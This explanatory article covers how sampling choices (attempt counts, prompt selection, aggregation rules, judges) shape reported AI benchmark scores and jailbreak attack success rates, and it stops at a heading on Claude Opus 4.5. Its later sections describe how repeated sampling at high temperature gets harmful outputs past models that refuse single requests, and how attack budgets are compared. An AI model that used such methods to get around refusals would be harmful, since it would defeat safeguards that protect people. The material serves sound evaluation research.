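# Disclosure of sampling procedures in AI capability and safety claims

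## Why an AI result needs a record of how it was sampled

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text a person gives it. The person's text is called the prompt, and the continuation is the output. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, and so do AI agents, which can also run software and take many steps toward a goal. These systems usually produce different outputs when given the same prompt twice.

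A report on what a model can do or refuses to do depends on how its writers collected the outputs. They decide how many times to run the model, which prompt wordings to try, which outputs to keep, and how to summarize them in one number or sentence. Those decisions are the sampling procedure, and disclosing it means publishing them with the result. Without them, a reader can't tell whether "the model solved X" or "the model refused Y" describes a single output, a rate over many outputs, or one output selected from a long search.

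### Where the variation comes from

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token by what is effectively a weighted random choice, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 90 percent and "Sydney" 6 percent. Out of a hundred runs, about six will name Sydney. The model then continues from the text with the chosen token added, so a different choice early on can make the rest of the output very different.

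The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors high-scoring tokens. A token with score z has a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is about 2.7 times as likely as the other at T = 1, 7.4 times at T = 0.5, and 22,000 times at T = 0.1. At T = 0, the software skips the draw and always takes the highest-scoring token.

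Developers mostly keep the randomness on purpose. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), variety among outputs tends to improve fluency, creativity and even correctness on reasoning tasks. The paper distinguishes this intentional randomness from "implementation randomness", which comes from the machines running the model.

Outputs can differ even at temperature zero because of implementation randomness. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the fullest explanation. Computers keep only a fixed number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which its chips add numbers. The same prompt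 can therefore get different answers on a quiet morning and a busy afternoon, if rounding changes which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that identical prompts repeated at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24 percent of runs from gpt-4o-mini and about 9 percent from llama3.1-8b, both small models. The texts were similar (word overlap averaged 0.89 and 0.97, where 1 is complete overlap), and a change of wording does not necessarily make a right answer wrong. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new text. Small differences do more harm in models that reason at length before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that, in these models, rounding differences in the early tokens can cascade into a different chain of thought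 and eventually affect accuracy.

Outside testers often can't reduce the randomness of a model's output. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any request that sets the temperature to a non-default value. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list the same possible error for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* reported that gpt-5-nano accepted only the value 1. To find out how much such a model's output varies, testers have to run the prompt many times and count the results.

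### Steady averages, unsteady answers

Chance affects an average much less than it affects a single answer. *Jais 3* (2026) reports three runs of each model in an Arabic-centric family on each benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), and almost 90 percent of the results moved by less than 1 point. The exceptions tended to be small benchmarks. On one with only 100 questions, the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, averaged 3.1 points.

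An average score can stay steady across runs while results on individual tests vary. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports five runs of one configuration, with a mean overall quality index of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. But of the 32 test points behind that index, the agent passed 15 in all five runs, failed 1 in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16. Scores on a single task can also vary widely. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

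Agents seem especially prone to variation between runs because each early choice shapes the steps after it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers ten runs each of six agent set-ups on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen, and many papers announce improvements no bigger than that. The problem is older than language models. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) traces it back to deep reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, and where by 2018 random variation had already made reported gains hard to interpret.

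A claim about an average over thousands of questions can be credible with few details about the sampling, but a claim about one task can't. Many of the claims that attract attention are about one task, such as that a model proved a particular theorem or refused a particular request.

### One puzzle, three headlines

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model can solve a logic puzzle with one right answer. An engineer writes four different prompts and runs each one 25 times. Each run is an attempt, which produces one output that someone can mark right or wrong. The prompts yield 2, 1, 5 and 2 right answers respectively. The per-attempt rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is therefore 10 out of 100, or 10 percent.

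The engineer could report 10 percent, but had already made some choices that could affect the result and still had many left to make. One choice already made was the number of attempts. At this rate, an engineer who gave up after five would have had a 59 percent chance (0.9^5) of seeing only wrong answers and might have reported that the model can't do the puzzle, while one who kept going until a right answer turned up would have reported that it can.

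The engineer also has to decide which outputs to leave out. Suppose 8 of the 100 attempts hit a length limit before giving an answer. If they count as failures, the rate is 10 in 100. If the engineer treats them as technical faults and drops them, it is 10 in 92, or nearly 11 percent. Either choice is defensible, and the difference here is small, but readers can judge it only if they know how many attempts the engineer made in total, including failures.

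The third prompt did best, with 5 out of 25, and the engineer may well decide that it was the proper prompt all along and report 20 percent. It may really be clearer than the others. But if all four prompts were equally good, with a one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt, the best of the four batches would still reach 5 or more about a third of the time. Running the third prompt another 25 times would help settle the question. If only 2 of the new attempts succeed, the 20 percent was probably due partly to luck.

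The last item is the aggregation rule, which turns several attempts into one reported outcome. Averaging gives the rates above. Counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeds gives a yes. A majority vote takes the most common answer, so if 9 of the 25 outputs from the third prompt share the same wrong answer and 5 have the right one, the vote returns the wrong one. Under best-of-N, the engineer produces N outputs and reports only the one that a scorer (often another model) ranks highest, so the result depends on how well the scorer recognizes a right answer.

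The log from the first day now supports three headlines:

- "AI model solves puzzle." Ten outputs solve it, and one would have been enough.
- "AI model solves puzzle one time in five." This is the per-attempt rate for the third prompt.
- "AI model fails puzzle." This is the majority vote for the third prompt.

None of these is false, and none includes the 10 percent figure. They differ because they describe different quantities. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a number stands for its estimand, and which estimand matters depends on how a person will use the outputs. Someone who can check any answer in a second may be happy to search a hundred outputs for a good one, while someone who has to act on the first output needs to know how often a single output is right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software work, where success in one attempt, success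 with retries, and success on every attempt are "three different questions".

Real logs can also give several pass rates, any of which a press release could report. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran 87 tasks five times each. The agent passed 24 tasks (28 percent) at least once and 12 (14 percent) every time. Its average pass rate over individual runs was 19.3 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to refusals, but while a small number of attempts makes a model look worse at solving puzzles, it makes a model look better at refusing. If a tester sends a prohibited request 100 times and the model declines 97 times, then "refuses", "refuses 97 percent of the time" and "complies if someone keeps asking" are all consistent with the results. A tester who asks only once will most likely see a refusal and may never learn that the model sometimes complies.

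### P-hacking and forking paths

Psychologists argued over similar choices more than a decade ago. Many of their experiments compare two groups and report a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which should limit false alarms to 5 percent of the cases where there is no effect.

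Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed how easily researchers can exceed that limit. They simulated experiments on random data with no real effect, 15,000 times per scenario. An imaginary researcher could make four ordinary choices when analyzing the data: choose among outcome measures, add participants if the first test was not significant, adjust for gender, and drop one of three experimental conditions. Choosing among outcome measures alone raised the false-positive rate to 9.5 percent. All four choices together raised it to 60.7 percent.

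Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment with 20 students. Students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were, by their birth dates, nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard a different song (p = .040), a difference the song could not have caused. The remedy they proposed was mostly disclosure. Authors should decide in advance when they will stop collecting data, list every variable they collected, and report every condition, including the ones that failed.

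P-hacking means trying many analyses and reporting one that reaches significance. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, came to regret the term because it suggests that researchers knowingly run test after test, and they had no reason to think that most do. They were worried about a problem that can arise without any such intent. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether the questions involve health care or the military. The expected pattern might appear only among men, only among women, or only as a difference between the two, and each version would fit the theory. The researcher sees one of these patterns in the data and runs one sensible test, but would have run a different, equally sensible test if the data had come out differently. The false positive rate then exceeds 5 percent even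 though the researcher ran only one analysis.

An engineer who reports the best of four prompts looks much like the imaginary researcher in the simulations. An engineer who stops at the first prompt because it worked, but would have rewritten it if it had failed, is closer to the case Gelman and Loken described. The comparison may not hold, though, because a correct answer to a puzzle is still correct however many wrong answers came before it.

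### The GPT-2 labels

An early example of disclosure in AI is *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the language model GPT-2. It included eight samples of the model's writing, each labeled with the number of tries it took. A news story about unicorns that spoke perfect English took 10 tries, a report of a stolen train carriage took one, and an acceptance speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy took 25. The eight samples took 70 tries in total. OpenAI also said that it took "a few tries to get a good sample", and that the model gave reasonable results about half the time on familiar topics. In a footnote, OpenAI said its staff had picked the samples by hand, which it called "meta-cherry-picking", though it thought them "not too unrepresentative".

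That was unusually frank, but it left much unclear. "10 tries" might mean the best of ten outputs, or the tenth output after nine bad ones. OpenAI did not report how many prompts it tried and left out, or how it decided that a sample was good. To weigh the unicorns, or the puzzle, a reader would need to know the number of attempts and the selection criteria, meaning the rule for which outputs count and which ones to show. The reader would also want a record of the prompt search, including every wording, setting and tool the team tried, and error bars, which show how much a score might move by chance. Finally, the reader would want preregistration, a plan for the test and its analysis that the team published before seeing any results.

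## How the number of attempts changes a score

A model that solves a puzzle in one attempt out of ten on average will almost certainly solve it at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Its score on that puzzle would be about 10% if the attempts are averaged, but nearly 100% if one success is enough.

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, so that 1 − p is the chance that it fails. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that k attempts all fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. Success within k attempts covers every other case:

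success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on a fraction p of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 10 percent, that chance is 41 percent in five attempts, 65 percent in ten and 93 percent in 25. Averaging over more attempts makes the 10 percent estimate more precise but doesn't raise it. Requiring success on every attempt lowers the score to p^k, so a model that is right 90 percent of the time gets ten in a row right only 35 percent of the time. The formula for at least one success also applies to adversarial tests, where a "success" is the model misbehaving.

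The formula assumes that p stays the same and that the attempts are independent, and either assumption can be wrong. An agent that keeps notes on its failures may do better on the fifth try than on the first. Attempts that all run into the same broken test environment will fail together. The formula also applies to one task at a time, so a benchmark's average score can't simply be used as p.

### Two models with the same average

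Suppose two models each take a benchmark of 100 tasks. Model A has a 10 percent chance of solving each task on every attempt. Model B always solves the same ten tasks and never solves the other ninety. Both average 10 percent on a single attempt, but within ten attempts, A solves about 65 tasks and B still solves ten.

Both models will score about 10 on a single run, so it takes a second run to distinguish them. B will solve the same ten tasks again, while A will solve a set that has about one task in common with its first. A is much better to run repeatedly if the user can check answers easily, but B is better if the user needs to know in advance which tasks are safe to hand over.

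Real models fall somewhere between A and B. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written Python problems called HumanEval. They show three example problems on which a single output from Codex had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of passing the tests, an average of 36 percent. The formula puts the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts at nearly 100 percent for the easiest problem, 84 percent for the middle one and 5 percent for the hardest, an average of 63 percent. Putting the 36 percent average into the formula instead would give 99 percent. Using the average this way overestimates the score whenever tasks differ in difficulty, and the error grows as they differ more.

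So a score on one attempt doesn't determine the score on many, and rankings can change along the way. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) collects HumanEval results for two OpenAI models (the "code-" names) and two from Meta:

| Model | One attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0% | 74.9% | 92.1% |
| Code-LLaMA-Python-13B | 43.3% | 77.4% | 94.1% |
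| code-cushman-001 | 33.5% | 54.3% | 77.4% |
| Code-LLaMA-7B | 33.5% | 59.6% | 85.9% |

The top two models swap places between one attempt and ten. The bottom two tie at one attempt but are 8.5 points apart at ten. The survey notes that different papers report inconsistent HumanEval scores, so the smaller gaps may come from differences in testing, though the 8.5-point gap is harder to explain that way.

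The best sampling temperature also depends on the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues found that for one mid-sized Codex model it was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred. A higher temperature produces more varied answers, which helps when only one has to succeed.

### Estimating success within k attempts

Programmers call success within k attempts pass@k. The obvious way to measure it is to produce k outputs per task and check whether any passes. This gives the right answer on average, but the total varies from one run to the next because each task contributes only a yes or a no.

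Chen and colleagues instead produced n = 200 outputs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed pass@k for k up to 100 with this estimator, averaged over all problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k outputs that contain only failures. For example, if one of four outputs is correct and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs leave out the correct output, so the estimate is 50 percent.

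Putting the measured rate, 25 percent, into the earlier formula instead of counting gives 44 percent, but Chen and colleagues warn that this method is biased. The curve flattens as p rises, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. If the true rate is 10 percent, pass@10 is 65 percent. A tester who measures 5 percent would calculate 40 percent, and one who measures 15 percent would calculate 80 percent. The two measured rates average 10 percent, but the two results average 60 percent instead of 65.

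The estimator works only if n is at least as large as k, and reports differ in the n they use. *PythonSaga* (2024) reports that most papers on code models give pass@1, and that StarCoder's evaluation used 200 outputs per problem for open models and 20 for models available only through a company's API. At k = 1 the estimator reduces to c/n, so the smaller sample doesn't bias the score but does make it noisier. For a problem with a 10 percent success rate, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 20 outputs and 2 with 200. An unbiased estimate of pass@100 is impossible with only 20 outputs, and readers can't check for this problem if a table gives pass@k without n.

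### Majority voting and picking one output

Pass@k makes sense only when something other than the model can recognize a correct answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing has a 94 percent chance of hitting the right one within ten attempts, so a model that guessed at random would score high if any success counted. For questions like these, developers often take a majority vote of many attempts.

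Voting over more attempts makes the model's most common answer more likely to be the final one. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60 percent of the time, a vote of five attempts is right 68 percent of the time and a vote of 25 is right 85 percent of the time. If the model picks the right answer only 40 percent of the time, the same votes are right 32 and 15 percent of the time. With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common, not a majority. A right answer that appears in 30 percent of outputs wins if the wrong answers are scattered, but loses if one wrong answer appears in 40 percent.

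This limits how much voting can raise a benchmark score. Imagine 100 two-option questions. The model is right 60 percent of the time on 70 of them and 20 percent of the time on the other 30, so its average score is 48. A majority vote over 25 attempts raises the score to about 59. Larger votes bring it close to 70 but never above, because voting makes the model wrong more often on the other 30 questions. Counting a question as correct if any of the 25 attempts is right would give a score of almost 100.

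Voting also requires answers that can match. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so for code the developer uses best-of-N, which needs a way to pick one output. Chen and colleagues found that Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct functions, solved 37.7 percent of HumanEval problems with one output and 77.5 percent with 100 outputs when unit tests were used to find a correct one. When they instead picked the output to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5 percent, a gain of 6.8 points out of a possible 39.8. Picking by total probability could be slightly worse than picking at random.

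When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported a score of 77.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. This was an average over ten trials, which made the score more precise without changing what it measured. Anthropic also reported a "high compute" score of 82.0 percent, equivalent to solving 24 more tasks. That score measured the success of one answer selected from several parallel attempts at each task. Anthropic discarded attempts that broke the tests visible in the software project, then used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Anthropic described both procedures but did not disclose how many parallel attempts it ran.

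### Comparisons that mixed the rules

Two models' scores are hard to compare when one model had 32 attempts at each question and the other had one. In December 2023 Google announced that its model Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against 86.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini reasoned through each question 32 times, and the software took the most common answer if enough of the outputs agreed. Otherwise it used the model's single most likely answer. GPT-4 gave one answer per question after seeing five solved examples.

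Google's technical report on Gemini compared Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 using the same methods. With one answer after five examples, GPT-4 led 86.4 percent to 83.7. With 32 reasoned outputs, Gemini led 90.0 percent to 87.3. The announcement's 3.6-point lead came from comparing Gemini's 32-output score with GPT-4's single-answer score. Voting may not account for all of Gemini's improvement, since the 32-output method also had the model reason before answering.

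The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, was more careful in December 2024. It published two scores for a preview version of OpenAI's o3: 75.7 percent with 6 samples per task and 87.5 percent with 1,024. The larger run used about 172 times as much computing. A reader who saw only the 87.5 percent, and compared it with another model's score from a handful of samples, wouldn't know that the last 12 points took so much more computing.

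In February 2025, xAI published a chart in which its Grok 3 models beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The Grok scores included results from taking the most common answer in 64 attempts, but the chart left out o3-mini-high's score under the same rule. TechCrunch reported that both Grok 3 models scored below o3-mini-high on first attempts. After OpenAI employees complained, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who also co-wrote the Codex paper, answered that OpenAI had published misleading charts of its own.

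### Launch tables in 2026

Some recent tables separate the configurations. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a family of models, has one column for its flagship, Sol, and another for Sol Ultra, which by default runs four agents in parallel and coordinates them:

| Benchmark | Sol | Sol Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 90.4% | 92.2% |
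| SEC-Bench Pro (software security) | 71.2% | 74.3% |

The four agents share work, so their attempts are not independent and the formula for success within k attempts doesn't apply. For comparison, four independent attempts at each BrowseComp task, with equal odds on every task, would give a score of 99.99 percent. The gain of 1.8 points suggests that this kind of extra effort doesn't fix most of the remaining failures.

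The announcement's text is less precise, crediting "GPT‑5.6 Sol" with the 92.2 percent that the table lists under Ultra, the four-agent setting. The best rival in that row, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, scored 88 percent and has no comparable four-agent column. Sol led by 2.4 points with one agent and 4.2 with four. The table has a similar problem with time limits. On ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, Sol passed 24.9 percent of tasks with two hours for each and 33.7 percent with six. The text compares the two-hour result with GPT-5.5's 15.1 percent, while the table puts the six-hour result next to the same 15.1.

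OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post from September 2026, shows how much a second number can add. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out the logic of a program without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0 percent of tasks in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 and 68.7 percent. If Sol had the same chance on every task, four attempts would have taken it to about 96 percent. Its actual score was far lower, so it must resemble model B more than model A. With three more attempts, Sol solved only 29 percent of the tasks it had failed at first, compared with 93 percent for Astra. Astra's first-attempt failures were mostly bad luck, while most of Sol's were on tasks it couldn't solve within four attempts.

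Such pairs are still uncommon. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published in the first week of September and complained that they included very little information about sampling strategy, prompts or tools. The companies copied many of their competitors' scores from other companies' announcements or from public leaderboards. Marie accepts reusing a score if the test conditions match, but a company may test its own new model at the highest setting and use older results at lower settings for its rivals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4 percent on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0 in Anthropic's table and 68.3 percent in Meta's. On AutomationBench, it scored 26.9 percent in one table and 50.3 percent in the other. Attempt counts may explain little of a gap that size, since the tools, time budgets and grading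 could all have differed, and the tables alone don't show the cause.

Two models in the same comparison can also be scored on different numbers of tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's note that Fable's leaderboard result leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model replaced Fable. Counting those nine tasks would widen the gap if Fable failed them all and narrow it if Fable passed them all.

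### Cost per task

Attempts cost money, so a higher score may only reflect a bigger budget. Suppose a cheap model succeeds on 30 percent of attempts at $1 each and an expensive one on 50 percent at $4 each. Four attempts with the cheap model cost the same as one with the expensive model and succeed at least once 76 percent of the time, provided that its chance of success is 30 percent on every task and the user can tell which output is right. If either condition fails, the expensive model may be better value.

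The number of attempts no longer captures all of the effort behind a score. A model that reasons for an hour can try several approaches, check them and discard the bad ones within what a tester would record as one attempt. Sol Ultra's four agents also deliver one result. The cost of a task includes all of this work, but elapsed time does not. For its multi-agent results, OpenAI counted the tokens and cost of every agent but only the lead agent's time.

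Models with similar scores can differ greatly in cost. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index and publishes the average cost of an index task. In its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), from the end of September, Google's Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 points but cost $1.99 and $3.26 per task. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52 at about 74 cents. For one more point, Argon cost 2.7 times as much as Sol, and Astra more than 4 times as much.

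At the top of the index in November was Claude Fable 5.2, with 65 points. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, it cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task, which made it the most expensive of the 73 models in the cost ranking. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the new GPT-6.2 Sol at 57, level with GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of its cost per task. (The index has shifted over time. GPT-6 Astra had 61.2 points in its launch table and 53 a few weeks later, so scores from different months don't compare.)

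A Princeton leaderboard for AI agents lists the cost of each result next to its accuracy. Its page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)* lists the model twice on CORE-Bench Hard with different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and retries. The model scored 44.4 percent with one scaffold, at a cost of $92.34, and 28.9 percent with the other, at $87.77. The higher-scoring run cost only about 5 percent more, so spending can't explain much of the 15.5-point gap, and the scaffold probably does.

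Dollar figures can also mislead because companies set the prices. Argon's $1.99 reflected a 50 percent launch discount. At the standard price, the same outputs would cost $3.98, more than Astra's. Argon averaged 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for Astra, and a token count would have shown that difference even during the sale.

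## Attack success rates and the attempts behind them

Safety testers also run a model many times, but for them a "success" usually means that the model misbehaved. In red teaming, people or programs attack a model to try to make it do something its developer prohibits. A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Testers summarize the results of both kinds of attack with an attack success rate (ASR).

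The number of attempts matters as much for attack success rates as it does for puzzles, but the incentives differ. Developers can make a model look safer by testing it with few attempts, and researchers can make a new attack look stronger by allowing it many.

### Attempts and goals

An attack success rate (ASR) can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals achieved at least once. Suppose a tester has ten goals, such as getting the model to write a scam email, and makes 20 attempts at each. If ten of the 200 attempts succeed, the attempt-level rate is 5 percent. The goal-level rate is 10 percent if all ten successes came on the same goal, and 100 percent if each goal had one success.

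Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) suggests a share of attacks, while the jailbreak studies they discuss report a share of goals. Some of those studies count a goal as met if any of many outputs is harmful, and others look at only one output. A researcher can therefore raise an ASR by choosing a more generous aggregation rule, without changing the attack or the model.

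### When two rates are comparable

One successful attack is enough to show that a weakness exists, but a claim that one model is safer than another needs comparable success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires the two rates to estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and measurement validity requires each rate to accurately measure the quantity it stands for.

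Their analogy for conceptual coherence is a medical trial. If 65 percent of patients on a new drug are alive after two years and 40 percent of patients on an old drug are alive after three, these percentages can't show which drug is better, however many patients took part, because they have different estimands.

Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mistake in a jailbreak study that reported an ASR of 89 percent for its own method and 31 percent for an established one, both against Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The study used one output per goal for the established method and 392 for its own. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392, and a judge decided whether that one was harmful. If a single output has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful output in 392 is 98 percent. The new method might still be better, but the 58-point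 gap can't show that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the established method 392 attempts per goal too.

They then reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, with 100 harmful requests and 49 outputs for each request under each of 49 sampling settings. The single-output ASR stayed near 20 percent under almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one harmful output in 49 rose as the settings made the outputs more varied.

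At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many requests but rose from practically zero to slightly more than zero for others, a change the averages did not show. If one request goes from 0 to 3 percent and another from 60 to 57, their average stays the same. But the chance of at least one success in 49 outputs rises from 0 to 78 percent for the first request and remains almost 100 percent for the second.

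Repeated sampling can therefore rival more elaborate attacks. One large evaluation compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models and counted a goal as met if any of about 50 outputs was harmful. Its baseline used the harmful requests without a jailbreak but sampled only one output for each, and it succeeded 31 percent of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 outputs for each unmodified request, the baseline's success rate rose to 83 percent. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88 percent, and most of the others had scored below 60 percent.

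Different judges produced the 83 and 88 percent figures, so the 5-point gap means little, though Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most outputs. They also used a very high temperature of 2.0. The result applies to testers who can control that setting, which some current models, including Claude Opus 5, don't allow. Even so, it's hard to attribute a method's 60 percent success rate to its ingenuity if asking the plain question 50 times may do better.

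### Who decides that an attack succeeded

The validity of an attack success rate (ASR) depends first on the requests used. Some of the "harmful" requests in the large evaluation were harmless, including one that asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. The evaluation also reported an ASR above 80 percent for political requests against two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. A model that answered all ten might therefore have violated the policy only once.

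The judge is another source of error. Testers rarely read thousands of outputs themselves, so a program or another model usually decides which ones count as successes. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. For single outputs, the ASR that a tester should expect to see is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

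Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50 percent, with a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on each. The measured ASR is still 60 percent for one system and 46 percent for the other. This happens if, for instance, the judge catches 90 percent of real successes and wrongly flags 30 percent of failures on the first system, but catches 76 percent and wrongly flags 16 percent on the second. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal that the gap comes from its errors rather than from a difference in safety.

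Extra attempts make false positives much worse when one success is enough to count a goal as achieved. If a model refused every request and a judge mistook 1 percent of refusals for compliance, the ASR on single outputs would be 1 percent. With 50 attempts per goal and independent judge errors, about 40 percent of goals would have at least one false success.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. It reports tests of eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. The simplest judge was keyword matching, which counts an output as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. The others were a classifier trained on human preferences and a larger language model that scored each output against written criteria.

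One method had a success rate of 96.0 percent when judged by keyword matching, 62.7 percent by the classifier and 2.7 percent by the language model. It ranked first of the eight methods under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under the language model. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of its outputs from one model and found that 31 only restated the request without answering it. Those outputs contained no refusal, so keyword matching counted them as successes.

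The language model was not always the strictest judge, since another method had no successes under the classifier and 37.3 percent under the language model. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for the outputs, so they couldn't calculate how often each judge was wrong. Their results of 96.0 and 2.7 percent show that at least one judge measured harmful answers poorly, and the 31 restated requests suggest that keyword matching did.

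The researchers also tried repeated sampling. When Llama 2 7B answered each of 50 unmodified requests once, none of the three judges found a success. When it answered each request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, an ordinary default, keyword matching found at least one success on all 50 requests, and the language model judge found at least one on 25. Some of the outputs were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and the judge may have been wrong about some of the 25. Still, the model was probably less safe than its perfect score with one output per request suggested.

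### Equal budgets

Many published comparisons give each attack whatever number of attempts its inventors chose. In Nguyen and colleagues' main benchmark, a method that produced up to 25 outputs per request had a success rate 32 percentage points higher on the model Vicuna than a method that produced one. When they allowed both methods up to five outputs, the first method's success rate was 50 points lower than the second's.

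They had also cut that method from five separate searches to one, so the output limit alone can't explain the reversal. With only 50 requests, a 32-point lead is a difference of 16 requests, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that their differences are statistically significant. Still, chance seems an unlikely explanation for an 82-point swing. Whichever change caused most of it, the original ranking depended on how the researchers set up the search.

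*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing attacks by giving each the same maximum number of calls, B, where each output from the model under attack counts as one call. ASR@B is the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded within B calls. Calculating it for every budget up to B gives a curve of success rate against budget.

Their August test of 11 attacks included an automated search called TAP and a method that repeatedly samples with small random changes. On 200 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5 percent after five calls, and the sampling method on 43.5 percent. After 100 calls, the sampling method had succeeded on 96.0 percent and TAP on 91.5 percent. TAP's early lead was 34 requests, while the sampling method's later lead was nine.

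He and colleagues chose calls over computing power because outsiders can count calls even when a company keeps its model private. Companies also limit usage and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests, which restricts how many calls a real attacker can make. But the number of calls doesn't capture all the resources an attack uses. Some methods use a second model to prepare their requests, and He and colleagues count calls to that model separately. The method with the highest average ASR, 98.7 percent within 100 calls, used its second model heavily.

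The reported average number of calls per request was 16.2 for TAP and 27.4 for the sampling method. An attacker who feared detection might prefer TAP even though its final success rate was lower.

Their protocol stops work on a request at the first success. That doesn't affect the share of goals met, but it can greatly change the attempt-level rate. For example, if half of all attempts succeed on one goal and none succeed on another, a tester who makes 100 attempts at each will see about 50 successes in 200 attempts, or 25 percent. A tester with the same budget who stops at the first success will make about two attempts at the first goal and all 100 at the second, for one success in about 102 attempts, or 1 percent. Both testers will report that the attacker met one goal out of two.

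### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

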